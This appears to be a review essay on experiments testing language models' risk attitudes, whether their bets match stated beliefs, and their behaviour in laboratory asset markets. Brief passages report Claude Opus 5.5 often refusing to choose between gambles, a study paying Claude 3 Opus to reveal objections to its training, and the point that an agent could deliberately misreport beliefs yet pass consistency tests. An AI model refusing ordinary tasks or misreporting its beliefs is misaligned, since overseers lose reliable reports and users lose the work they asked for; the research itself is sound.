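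Claude Opus 5 accepted a guaranteed 14 instead of the gamble, and said that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. On the price list, this choice counts as extreme risk aversion. That label is wrong if the model's explanation is true, because a certainty equivalent measures risk attitude only if the agent wants more of what is at stake. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated risk attitudes from how much models value each good, and that a model's explanation may not be its real reason.

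The procedure is also limited because a model's risk attitude can change with the stakes. When the researchers raised a gamble's average payoff from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk-neutral to valuing the gamble about 8% below its average payoff. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 went from about 5% below to 15% below, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 10% to 24%. Two less advanced models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of neutral throughout. GPT-5.6 Sol's pattern is roughly what expected utility theory predicts for a person with savings. The models may have learned to be more cautious at higher stakes from human examples, or from training that encourages such caution.

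Investment settings seem to make models more cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were close to risk neutral in most scenarios but strongly risk averse when choosing a fund for teachers' pensions. This may also help explain the results of Buchanan and Foster. Their menus state each portfolio's expected return, so maximizing it only required picking the larger number. All twelve models still gave up return to reduce risk, which can't be because they were unable to calculate it. The models may have learned the standard view in finance that a high standard deviation is undesirable.

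Some new models are risk averse rather than risk neutral. Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk averse in six of thirteen scenarios, and its successor, Opus 5.5, was even more cautious and often refused to choose.

### More human or more calculating?

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, report a trend that seems to go the other way. They gave twelve models six questions that psychologists had used to show that people's preferences violate expected utility theory, and ten questions about biased beliefs. More advanced models answered the belief questions more accurately, but their answers to the preference questions were more human-like. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, Claude 3 Opus to four, and Gemini 1.5 Pro to five, although Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten belief questions right.

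One of the six comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In the first case, you receive $1,000 and choose between a sure $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. In the second, you receive $2,000 and choose between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The final amounts are the same in both cases, either $1,500 for sure or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure amount in the first case and gamble in the second.

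The two studies barely overlap in the models they tested. The most advanced models that Bini and colleagues tested were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, and GPT-4 belongs to the oldest generation in the price-list experiment. Models may have become more human-like up to GPT-4's generation and more calculating afterwards.

The questions also differ. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, every option has the same average payoff, so a model that calculates expected values must break the tie some other way in both cases. Bini and colleagues classify taking the sure amount both times as rational. They would classify a risk-neutral model that gambled both times as neither rational nor human-like, even though its choices are consistent with expected utility theory. A model could therefore be risk-neutral on a price list and human-like on this question.

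The question is also famous, so a model may reproduce an answer from its training data. Telling the models to think as rational investors slightly increased the share of rational answers. But when the prompt also summarized Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told the models to avoid those mistakes, they gave fewer rational answers and more human-like ones, which is consistent with the models repeating what they were trained on.

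### From lotteries to advice

People don't often ask a chatbot to choose between a coin flip and ten tokens. They do ask whether to change careers. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested whether standard measures of risk attitude predict the advice that models give. They used eight measures on 54 models:

- Two were surveys. One asks how likely the respondent is to do 30 things, such as take a skydiving class.
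- Two were sets of price lists. One offered chances of winning $10, and the other had prizes from $1,000 to $1 billion.
- Four used personal dilemmas, which came either from real chatbot conversations or from people in the experiment. For each set, the models wrote advice and also rated pairs of replies, one riskier than the other.

They also recruited 547 people, who took the skydiving survey and the $10 lotteries, with a chance of being paid according to their choices. Of these, 254 wrote dilemmas and rated two chatbots' replies, and the other 293 wrote advice on those dilemmas. The main analysis covers the 29 models that did well enough on basic questions about risk and gave consistent enough answers.

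Models with higher survey scores preferred riskier advice. Each extra point on the survey's seven-point scale was associated with a 0.53-point increase in preference for the riskier reply, on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.17 for people. Survey scores accounted for 28% of the variation in this preference between models, but less than 2% between people. Lottery choices did not predict the preference in either group.

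Fish and colleagues conclude that surveys predict more about models than about people. Noise may explain part of the difference. Each person rated replies to two dilemmas, while each model rated replies to 508 dilemmas several times, so the models' scores are much more precise.

Models' survey scores also predicted the advice they wrote. Each additional point on the survey was associated with a 5-percentage-point increase in how often a model recommended the riskier option. The models' scores ranged only from 2.1 to 3.3, so this amounts to a difference of about 6 or 7 percentage points between the most cautious model and the boldest. Here the models differed from people, whose survey scores did not predict the advice they wrote.

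These findings passed several checks. Two other AI judges ranked the models' written advice almost exactly as the first had. The ratings hardly changed when different models rewrote the replies in their own style. The link between the survey and the written advice held under three versions of the prompts and at the two higher levels of reasoning, but it disappeared at the lowest level. Five newer models also fell loosely along the same line.

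The 29 models come from only six companies, which remains a weakness because models from the same company tend to resemble one another. In the published scores, Claude models answer the survey more boldly than GPT models and also prefer riskier advice. But among the seven Claude models, and among the six Gemini models, those with higher survey scores did not prefer riskier advice. The survey may therefore be better at distinguishing companies than models from the same company.

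The small lotteries didn't predict the models' advice because the models' scores varied too little. Fourteen of the 29 models got the score of an agent that maximizes expected value and takes the sure payment in a tie. People's scores varied ten times as much. The models differed more in the large lotteries, which they valued at between 5% and 51% below the average payoff, but these scores didn't predict advice either. Claude Opus 5 had the fourth-highest survey score but was one of the most cautious models in the large lotteries. Fish and colleagues suggest that its survey answers reflect openness to new experiences, while its lottery answers reflect caution about money.

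This is a reason to doubt that a model has a single attitude to risk. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), however, reports that most models kept their relative position, from cautious to bold, across very different tasks, including steering a drone and deciding which patients to treat. The results are compatible, since a model's decisions in one structured task may predict its decisions in another well but its career advice poorly.

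### Whose attitude is it?

In Fish and colleagues' lottery questions, someone who had been offered a gamble asked the model for advice. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was risk-neutral when it played for tokens, valued the large lotteries 39% below their average payoff. The larger sums and longer odds probably explain some of this difference, but choosing for somebody else may also have made the model more cautious.

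Mikaelson and colleagues varied this directly. They told models that the tokens would go to the model itself, to a person or to another AI system, and asked them to estimate what the person or the other system would want. The certainty equivalents for a gamble that averages 10 tokens were:

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
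| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Five of the nine models tested treated the recipients differently, and all five were most cautious when the recipient was a person. Real consequences, or at least the mention of them, usually made the models more cautious. When each token was worth $10 to the person, Gemini's certainty equivalent fell by another 0.67 tokens, but GPT-5.6 Sol's still didn't change.

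If a model follows the instruction, its figure in the middle column reflects what it believes people want, not just its own attitude to risk. That belief can be wrong. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 valued the person's gamble at about 2 tokens (10% of the prize) below its average payout. The people recruited by Fish and colleagues valued their own gambles at only 4% of the prize below the average payout. The gambles differed, but the comparison suggests that these two models overestimate how cautious people are.

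A model might also follow a professional norm. When Claude Opus 5 chose the safer pension fund, it cited the duties of someone who manages other people's savings. A researcher could test for this by telling the model how much risk the customer wants. If its choices change to match, its caution came from a guess about the customer. A norm or a preference of the model's own would be harder to change.

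The dilemma writers' survey scores had no clear effect on how risky the models' advice was. But the models never saw those scores, and the estimated effect of 3 percentage points per survey point is too uncertain to distinguish from the 5 percentage points for the model's own score. These results therefore don't show that the model's attitude matters more than the user's. The differences between companies do suggest that when someone asks for advice without mentioning risk, the answer depends partly on which company's chatbot they use.

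## Do a model's bets match its stated beliefs?

A language model usually cannot keep its winnings and may not want them. Its bets may still reflect its beliefs, and researchers can check this by comparing its bets with the probabilities it states when asked. What the comparison shows depends partly on how the promised payoff affects the model.

### What a payoff is to a model

A payoff can act as an instruction. Telling a model to maximize its final balance defines which decisions count as good, and the model can pursue that target without wanting the money, just as a chess program plays to win without a prize. A payoff can also cue the model to try harder, because people in the training text often do so when money is at stake. Or the model may actually want what is on offer, as paid human subjects do.

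Offers of money seem to affect models only weakly. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), the small open-weight model Mistral 7B rated its motivation for a task at 81 without an offer and 85 with one, but its performance score fell slightly, from 5.11 to 5.01. The threat of losing money raised the rating to 89 but had no significant effect on performance.

A model might care more about what happens to others. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested this by having seven models do the same writing or translation task twice, with prompts that differed only in what success would bring about, such as saving the lives of one species or another. Judges who could not see the promised outcomes then compared the two pieces of work. The models did not do better work for the outcomes they preferred. Their preferences could still be real, since a model that already does its best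 cannot try harder.

Preferences are easier to see in advice. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) reports that five frontier models gave donation advice that matched their stated preferences, and refused more often to recommend donations to recipients they liked less. *Value Leakage* (2026) made a donation depend on whether a model's numerical estimate passed a threshold, and reported that models' values silently shape their answers. If so, tying a forecast to a good cause may distort the forecast, just as a stake in an event can distort a person's report about it.

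Few experiments have used real money. The AI safety researcher Greenblatt offered Claude 3 Opus money for revealing that it objected to its training, and donated $4,000 to causes based on its requests. The money made little difference to how often it objected. In *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues gave eleven agents a card with $5 on it to spend as they liked. Seven refused, one stalled and three donated the money to charity. A ChatGPT agent that remembered its user's work in computer security chose a digital-rights group, while the same agent without that memory chose Doctors Without Borders. The sample is tiny and the paper is partly a joke. Some agents also refused because they suspected fraud or because of rules about handling cards, so their refusals are weak evidence about whether they value money.

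Scoring rules encourage honesty only in an agent that wants the reward. But a model's bets could carry information about its beliefs even if the model does not want the reward.

### Stake size as a sign of confidence

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) tested models' predictions with and without bets in a made-up currency called LLMCoin. Six language models answered 100 math and logic questions, each getting between 22% and 97% right. Three other models, from the Grok, Mistral and Qwen families, then predicted which answers were right after seeing each question and a short description of the model that had answered it. In the control condition they only made predictions, while in the betting condition they also staked between 1 and 100,000 coins on each prediction at even odds. They started with a million coins and were told to maximize their final balance. Each predicting model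 did three runs per condition, for a total of 5,400 predictions in each condition.

The predictions were 81.5% accurate with betting and 79.1% without. With only nine runs per condition, this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). Over the four rounds, accuracy rose by 12 percentage points with betting and 3 without. But the betting runs started 4 points lower, and their feedback included an updated balance as well as the correct answers. So it isn't clear that the prospect of winning coins caused the larger improvement.

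The size of the stakes was more informative:

| Stake in LLMCoin | Number of bets | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

Only two of the 170 largest bets were wrong. This could happen without the models wanting coins. They had to write some number, and in the text they learned from, people bet more when they are sure. If a model tends to bet more when its prediction is right, for whatever reason, the stake works as a confidence rating. A researcher can then look up how often past bets of a given size were correct, without assuming anything about what the coins are worth to the model.

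Motivation matters more when a researcher calculates a probability from a single stake, as in the earlier example of 40 dollars at even odds. That calculation needs a utility function, and the one implied by the instruction to maximize the final balance doesn't seem to fit the models. An agent that cared only about its average balance would have bet 100,000 coins on each of its ten or so safest predictions in the first round and one coin on each of the others. The models spread their coins much more widely. In one run, Qwen bet a single coin on every prediction in the first round, which can hardly reflect its confidence.

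The table also exaggerates the link between stakes and confidence. A model made 150 bets per round, so it could stake an average of less than 7,000 coins per bet in the first round. By the last round, the average balance allowed about 29,000 per bet. Large bets were therefore more likely to come late, when predictions were more accurate anyway. This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy in the last round was 87%, well below 99%, but comparing bets within a round would be better. In the control condition, models gave only yes-or-no answers, so the experiment doesn't show that betting reveals more than asking a model how confident it is.

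A model's bets on itself can be much less reliable. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate policy questions in pairs. After each of three speeches, each model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory, which the researchers treated as its probability of winning. The two sides' chances must add up to 100%, so an average bet above 50 shows overconfidence even without a judge. The average bet was 72.9 after the opening speeches and 83.3 after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the 60 debates between different models, both sides' final bets were 75 or higher.

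Each debater had seen its own latest speech but not its opponent's. This may have helped raise the bets, although a careful debater would have allowed for it. When models debated copies of themselves, their average bet rose from 64 to 75. When the prompt also said that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average bet still rose from 50 to 57.

Todasco's models learned after every round which predictions had been wrong, while the debaters received no such feedback. The debaters were also judging their own arguments rather than another model's arithmetic. Either difference could explain why large bets were so much more informative in one experiment than in the other.

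Models with similar beliefs can also bet differently. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) found that four frontier agents made similar forecasts over 104 matches but differed sharply in their betting discipline. Someone who saw only their stakes could have wrongly inferred that the agents disagreed about the matches.

### Bets against the model's own forecasts

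In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) directly compared models' bets with their stated beliefs. They gave seven models 100 dollars each and told them which utility function to maximize. Suppose a model's stated probability for an event is 80% and the market price implies 60%. The model should bet on the event under either of two common utility functions. It should bet all 100 dollars with linear utility, which values every dollar equally, and 50 dollars with logarithmic utility.

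The researchers first had the models bet on a fair coin, with the market pricing heads at 25% or 75%. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash always made the best possible bet. Only Gemma 2 9B ever bet on the wrong side. So most of the models could do the task when the probability was obvious.

The main experiment used questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had opened after the models' training data ended. Pal and colleagues asked for each model's forecast in one prompt, then showed it the market's probability in another and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side its forecast implied, and the GPT models bet against their own forecasts more often than not. Assuming logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet, on average, than a bet of zero would have been.

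The models saw the market price only when betting, and they may reasonably have learned something from it. But that can't explain why they bet on the wrong side. If a model thinks an event is 80% likely and sees a price of 60%, any average of the two numbers, such as 65%, is still above the price and would justify a smaller bet on the same side.

A better explanation may be that the forecasts were poor measures of belief. For one measure, the model had to answer "T" or "F", and the researchers calculated its confidence from the logits. The model could not reason before answering, and the resulting probabilities were badly calibrated. But the bets also diverged from the forecasts when models stated a probability in words. The sides each model chose under the two utility functions had a correlation of about 90%, so the bets were fairly stable and were guided by something the forecasts did not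 capture.

Pal and colleagues think the mismatch probably comes from both the measures and the models, and that a model may have no fixed confidence that guides all its behavior. In their other experiments, the links between confidence and behavior were mostly in the right direction but weaker than a consistent agent would show. Models were somewhat more likely to use a search tool when unsure of an answer and to defend an answer when sure of it. Better-calibrated models were hardly more consistent (the average correlation was 0.17), though seven models are too few to settle this.

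*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) also found a mismatch between beliefs and moves in a game with hidden information. The rate of illegal moves rose from 1.2% to 20% as games went on, so the model may simply have been losing track of the game. Long tasks may widen the gap between beliefs and actions in this way.

### Testing a stated belief without knowing the utilities

Pal and colleagues had to tell the models which utility function to use, and a model that ignored the instruction would look inconsistent even if it acted on its stated belief. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents two tests that avoid this problem. The researchers asked models for the probability that a patient had an illness and, in a separate context window, asked them to diagnose the illness, rule it out, or defer. The researchers also knew, or could simulate, whether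 each patient had the illness.

The *sufficiency* test checks whether a model's decisions use information about the illness that its stated probability leaves out. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses 50 of them and clears the rest. If 20 of the diagnosed patients and 10 of the others have the disease, the 30% is accurate on average, but the diagnosed patients are twice as likely to have it. The model's decisions must have used information missing from its stated probability.

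This test works whatever the model's utilities are, because they are the same for every patient. A model that gives more weight to avoiding missed illnesses will diagnose more people than one that gives more weight to avoiding false alarms. But if two patients have the same probability of illness, either model should make the same decision for both, apart from random variation unrelated to the illness. So once we know the stated probability, also knowing the decision should not help us predict who is ill.

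The *monotonicity* test checks whether decisions move in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. With two options, the model should choose one of them increasingly often. With three, the researchers score each option by how much more valuable it is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. Suppose ruling out the illness scores 0, deferring 0.5 and diagnosing 1. If the model rules out the illness for 80% of the group with the lowest stated probabilities and defers on 20%, the average score is 0.1. If it rules out the illness for 50% of the next group, defers on 30% and diagnoses 20%, the average rises to 0.35. The researchers don't know the real scores, so they use a linear program to search for any scores that make the average rise from each group to the next, and the model fails only if there are none.

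A model needs to pass both tests, because one that reported random probabilities and made random decisions would pass the sufficiency test, since its decisions would contain no information. Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both, some agent that really holds the stated beliefs would produce the same pattern of probabilities, decisions and illnesses. This agent maximizes expected utility minus a penalty that depends only on how it spreads its choices. The penalty allows for random errors or a habit of sticking to a default. No further test of the same data could show that the model is not such an agent.

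The proof assumes that the utility of a decision depends only on whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model considers a missed illness worse in older patients, who are also ill more often. Its decisions would then reveal extra information about the illness, and it would fail the sufficiency test even if it reported its beliefs honestly. Yamin and colleagues accept this because utilities that could vary with every detail of a patient would explain any decisions. An honest model could also fail because its reports vary randomly around its real belief, in which case its decisions may reflect the belief better than a single report does.

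The four tasks involved heart disease, diabetes, feverish children and crying infants, with 200 patients in each. The researchers tested GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All 16 combinations of task and model failed the sufficiency test. The researchers measured how badly each one failed by predicting the illness from the stated probability alone, then adding the model's decision and checking how much the prediction improved.

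| Model | Average reduction in prediction error from adding the decision | Tasks with strictly monotone decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

For the stronger models, the stated probability therefore contained most of the information in the decision. Adding the decision clearly improved the prediction in only eight of the 16 combinations. In some cases, though, the stated probability left out more than it did on average. On heart disease, adding the decision reduced the error by 22% for DeepSeek and 10% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and on diabetes it reduced the error by about 30% for Llama.

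Decisions were strictly monotone in nine combinations. In six more, the data were consistent with decisions that never moved in the wrong direction, but did not establish strict monotonicity. Only Llama's decisions about fever clearly violated monotonicity. Its decisions about crying infants showed the clearest monotone pattern of all, but also the worst result on one measure of sufficiency. Llama's decisions can evidently follow its stated probability while also depending on much that the probability leaves out.

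Passing both tests would be only limited evidence that a model reports its true beliefs. A model that always reported half its true probability would pass, because the halved numbers contain the same information and rise and fall with the true ones. The tests also allow any utilities, so a model could pass even if it diagnosed an illness less often when it reported a higher probability of that illness. Its choices would fit an agent that wants to be wrong, like the reversed planners of Armstrong and Mindermann. Yamin and colleagues also point out that a sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass.

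A model can also make consistent decisions while giving inconsistent probabilities. The researchers asked models for the overall chance of an illness, then for the chance among patients with and without some further characteristic. The weighted average of the two separate answers should equal the overall one, but it often didn't. Models that did well on the other tests did not necessarily do better on this one.

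### Gambles on the model's own answers

These medical tasks didn't specify the penalties for mistakes. If researchers specify the penalties and vary them, they can see whether the model's threshold for acting changes as it should. Suppose a model earns one point for a correct answer, loses ten for a wrong one and gets nothing for declining. It should answer only if it is at least 91% (10/11) sure.

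Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points for ten models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The models answered nearly every question, whatever the penalty. On a very hard set of questions, GPT-5 mini's stated confidence averaged 67% at penalties of ten or more, so it should have declined often. When the researchers instead decided whether it should answer by applying the correct threshold to its stated confidence, its score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

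These models are probably not risk-seeking, even though their choices make them look that way. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) shows why. In one condition, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so any agent that preferred more points to fewer should have declined, whatever its attitude to risk. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, declined only 6% to 42% of difficult science questions. When the researchers replaced the questions with a pure gamble on four options, the same models declined 93% to 99% of the time.

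The models could evidently work out when a gamble was bad, but they rarely did so while answering a question. Wu and colleagues then split the task into separate prompts for the answer, the confidence and the decision. With a penalty of eight points, GPT-4o's score on the science questions improved from −3.21 to −0.05, where 1 is perfect. Listing the same steps in a single prompt didn't reliably help. Models learn in training to answer questions, and this habit may lead them to answer even when the payoffs make it a bad gamble. A researcher who fitted a risk attitude to the original choices would mostly be measuring this habit.

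None of the models in these two studies is newer than December 2025. Newer models more often calculate expected values on price lists, and they may do so in these studies' tasks too. But good performance on lotteries with stated odds is poor evidence that they would, because the older models also did well on pure gambles.

### One threshold in eight descriptions

If a model acts on a stable belief, it should also make equivalent decisions when the same payoffs come in a different form. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) described each decision in eight ways, including as a bet, an insurance purchase and a choice between a flat fee and a contingency contract. The 200 cases came from 20 areas, such as loan defaults, machine failures and students dropping out. In each description, acting has the higher average payoff if the event's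 probability is above a threshold. The table shows three of the descriptions for a threshold of one sixth, or 17%. The last column gives the threshold for a cautious agent with $1,000 and logarithmic utility.

| Description | If the model acts | If it does not act | Cautious agent's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Pays 100 for full protection | Loses 600 if the event happens | 11% |
| Bet | Wins 500 if the event happens, loses 100 if not | Wins and loses nothing | 21% |
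| Contingency contract | Receives 600 if the event happens | Receives 100 for certain | 20% |

The researchers tested six small open-weight models from the Gemma and Qwen families. When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply. The larger models were hardly more consistent than the smaller ones.

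Some of these contradictions may reflect caution. The researchers count any decision with the worse average payoff as an error. But insurance removes a risk and a bet adds one, so the cautious agent in the table would buy the insurance and decline the bet if it thought the event 15% or 19% likely. The researchers would mark one of those two decisions wrong at either probability, even though the agent is consistent. Ordinary caution probably can't explain errors as frequent as these, but researchers could use the design to measure caution by checking whether a model accepts insurance more readily than an equivalent bet at the same stated belief.

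The models' stated beliefs also changed. Yamin and colleagues first asked for each probability without mentioning payoffs, then asked again as part of the decision. The evidence was the same both times, but when the models answered without reasoning, their probabilities shifted by 16 to 24 percentage points, after an adjustment for random variation. This is a problem for methods that vary prices and assume beliefs stay fixed. The problem may not arise for every kind of belief, since in the experiment by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, the models' confidence in their own answers hardly changed with the penalty.

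The researchers then fine-tuned the models to repeat the probability they had given before seeing the payoffs, and to choose the option with the higher average payoff given that probability. They never showed the models the actual outcomes, so the training taught consistency rather than accuracy. It reduced contradictions in every model, including in areas the training had left out.

The improvement carried over less well to new descriptions. When training included neither bets nor trading contracts, for example, the models learned less about handling them. When training left out any one of the four such pairs of related descriptions, models trained to answer without reasoning still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of decisions. Models trained to reason first did best on familiar descriptions, where the three strongest made errors in under 2% of cases. But on unfamiliar kinds, three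 of the six did worse than their untrained versions did when those also reasoned first. The stability of beliefs followed the opposite pattern, carrying over well to new descriptions but less well to new areas.

The models may therefore have learned how to handle particular types of offer more than a general rule for turning beliefs into decisions. Such training would make a model's beliefs easier to infer from its choices, at least for familiar offers. It would also teach the model to ignore risk, so a later estimate of its risk attitude would reflect the target its trainers chose.

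## Laboratory asset markets populated by language models

Betting on an interest-rate cut requires a view about the central bank, but buying a share also requires a view about other traders, because they determine its later price. Economists study beliefs about other traders with two standard laboratory designs. Participants trade in one and only forecast prices in the other.

### What orders and forecasts can identify

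The trading design goes back to the 1988 experiments of Williams and colleagues, in which a share's fundamental value falls with each dividend. Some later versions keep the value constant, including the one Henning and colleagues gave to language models. Each trader starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earns 5% interest per period, and each share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability. After the last period, the experimenter buys back every share for 14 units. The average dividend of 0.7 is 5% of 14, so a share bought for 14 earns the same average return as cash.

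Suppose a trader bids 19 for a share halfway through. As in the original design, the trader may be confused or hope to resell at a higher price. If it expects to get 20 in the next period, the share is now worth up to (20 + 0.7)/1.05 = 19.71 to it. The bid may also be tactical, because all trades in a round take place at a single price. A trader that expects this price to be 14 can bid 19 to make sure of buying.

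Caution about uncertain dividends barely lowers the price a trader would pay here. A trader with logarithmic utility and the starting portfolio would pay about 0.04 units less than 14 for a share it meant to keep. The risk that the price will fall before the trader can resell may be much larger, and it again depends on what other traders do.

Williams and colleagues inferred traders' expectations from the balance of orders. Prices tended to rise more, or fall less, after periods with many bids relative to offers, and the researchers took this excess demand as a sign that traders hoped to profit from rising prices. Bubbles became less common as traders gained experience.

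The size of a position also depends on what other investments are available. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) had GPT-5.2 agents trade contracts on a made-up event and state its probability with each trade. A contract that costs 90 cents and has a 95% chance of paying a dollar gains 5.6% on average, which is attractive over four days but not over two years if a safe asset pays 8%. The agents ended up with 75% of their wealth in contracts when the event was four days away, but only 17% when it was two years away, although their information about the event was just as good. Paying interest on the contracts raised the two-year share to 62%. An observer who saw only the holdings could conclude that the agents lacked confidence in their forecasts when they actually had a better investment available.

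Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2008), in *Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments*, removed the trading decision. Six participants advise pension funds by forecasting the next price of a share, for 50 periods, and a computer sets the price by the rule

price now = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05,

where 3 is the average dividend and the interest rate is 5%. The fundamental value is 3/0.05 = 60, and if everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60. But if everyone forecasts 100, the price is 98.1, so a mistake that everyone shares nearly comes true. Participants know the dividend and the interest rate but not the equation. For each forecast, they earn 1,300 points minus about 26.5 times the squared error, and nothing if the error exceeds 7. Those who forecast 100 would earn about 1,204.

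These payments make a forecast a much more direct measure of belief than an order, but the belief is about the next price, not what the share is worth. A participant who has worked out that the value is 60 should still forecast about 98 if the others will keep forecasting 100. Participants also have a small opportunity to forecast strategically, because each new forecast moves the current price, which the computer compares with the participant's previous forecast. Participants who don't know the equation would find this hard to exploit.

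Researchers can also collect forecasts along with orders, as Henning and colleagues did with language models and people. If the trader who bids 19 forecasts a price of 20, it is probably speculating. If it forecasts 14, it is either confused or bidding high to make sure of a trade.

### Trading close to fundamental value

Henning and colleagues ran three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the same model in every market, and compared them with 19 human markets. Prices in the Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o markets typically stayed within one unit of 14. Prices were typically about 4 units from 14 for Grok-2 and 5 for GPT-3.5, while the average human price was typically 21 units away. Grok-2 and GPT-3.5 both produced bubbles, but GPT-3.5's never burst. Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below 14 before recovering, which ordinary caution about dividends can't explain.

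GPT-4o's average error in forecasting the current round's price was 0.04 units, compared with 1.54 for people, but forecasting is easy when the price hardly moves. The models' trading strategies also varied less than people's. This is unsurprising for 20 copies with the same prompt, and it doesn't show that language models in general trade alike. When four copies of each model traded together, prices stayed near 14 in two of three markets and formed a bubble in the other.

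A second experiment casts doubt on how general these results are. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) tested 14 models with the same dividends, interest rate and starting portfolios as the first experiment, but over 20 periods instead of 30. Although the instructions gave the fundamental value as exactly 14, the typical distance from it was 4.3 units for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5.3 for GPT-4o, about six times as large as in the first experiment. The prompts and other details differed between the two experiments, and evidently these differences mattered a lot. Results also varied between closely related models, with a typical distance of almost 11 units for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.2 for Llama 3.3 70B.

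### Bubbles in the forecasting market

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, put 15 models into the forecasting design. Their instructions closely followed those for people, and each agent had to justify its forecast before giving it. In the first set of markets, all six forecasters were copies of one model. Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods. Five models produced bubbles:

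| Forecasters | Markets with a bubble | Average highest price | Periods from start to peak | Periods for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMO-Think | 100% | 954 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3-mini | 100% | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| o3 | 100% | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| People | 83% | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |

The experiment capped forecasts at 1,000, and several of these bubbles ended only because forecasts reached that cap. Bubbles among human participants grew more slowly than the models' bubbles and burst faster than most of them.

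GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash forecast 60 or very close to it. The other seven models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o Mini, formed no bubbles, but at least 79% of each model's agents made forecasts that were biased according to a standard statistical test. The absence of a bubble is therefore not evidence that a market's forecasters have worked out the value.

A high price also does not prove that anyone is mistaken. A price of 100 is correct if everyone expects 102 next period, because (102 + 3)/1.05 = 100. Forecasts can stay correct as long as the gap between the price and 60 grows by 5% per period. In 95% of Qwen3-14B's markets, the gap grew significantly faster, which suggests that the agents extrapolated the trend too aggressively.

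Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles form only when forecasters are capable enough to project an accelerating trend but not capable enough to settle on the fundamental value. In support of this, Qwen3-14B formed no bubbles when they turned its reasoning off. Agents in markets with bubbles also rarely mentioned the fundamental value in their justifications.

### How advanced models switched strategy

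The researchers then put one Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini agent in a market with five Qwen3-14B agents. Both models began by forecasting a price of 60, but that forecast earns nothing once the price passes 67, and both switched to following the trend.

GPT-5 Mini first blended the fundamental value with the trend and later relied on the trend alone. It averaged 320 points per period, less than the Qwen agents in its markets. Gemini-3-Flash wrote about how the other participants were probably forecasting, predicted their forecasts and chose its own accordingly. It averaged 536 points, more than the Qwen agents. Bubbles took 6.1 periods to peak with Gemini in the market and 9.2 with GPT-5 Mini, compared with 6.6 when all six agents were Qwen.

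In the markets of six Gemini-3-Flash agents, every forecast was 60, the fundamental value. An observer who saw only these markets could not tell whether the model always forecasts the fundamental value or forecasts whatever the other participants' behavior implies, because the others were also forecasting 60. As in inverse reinforcement learning, distinguishing the two rules requires a different environment, in this case a market where the other participants behave differently.

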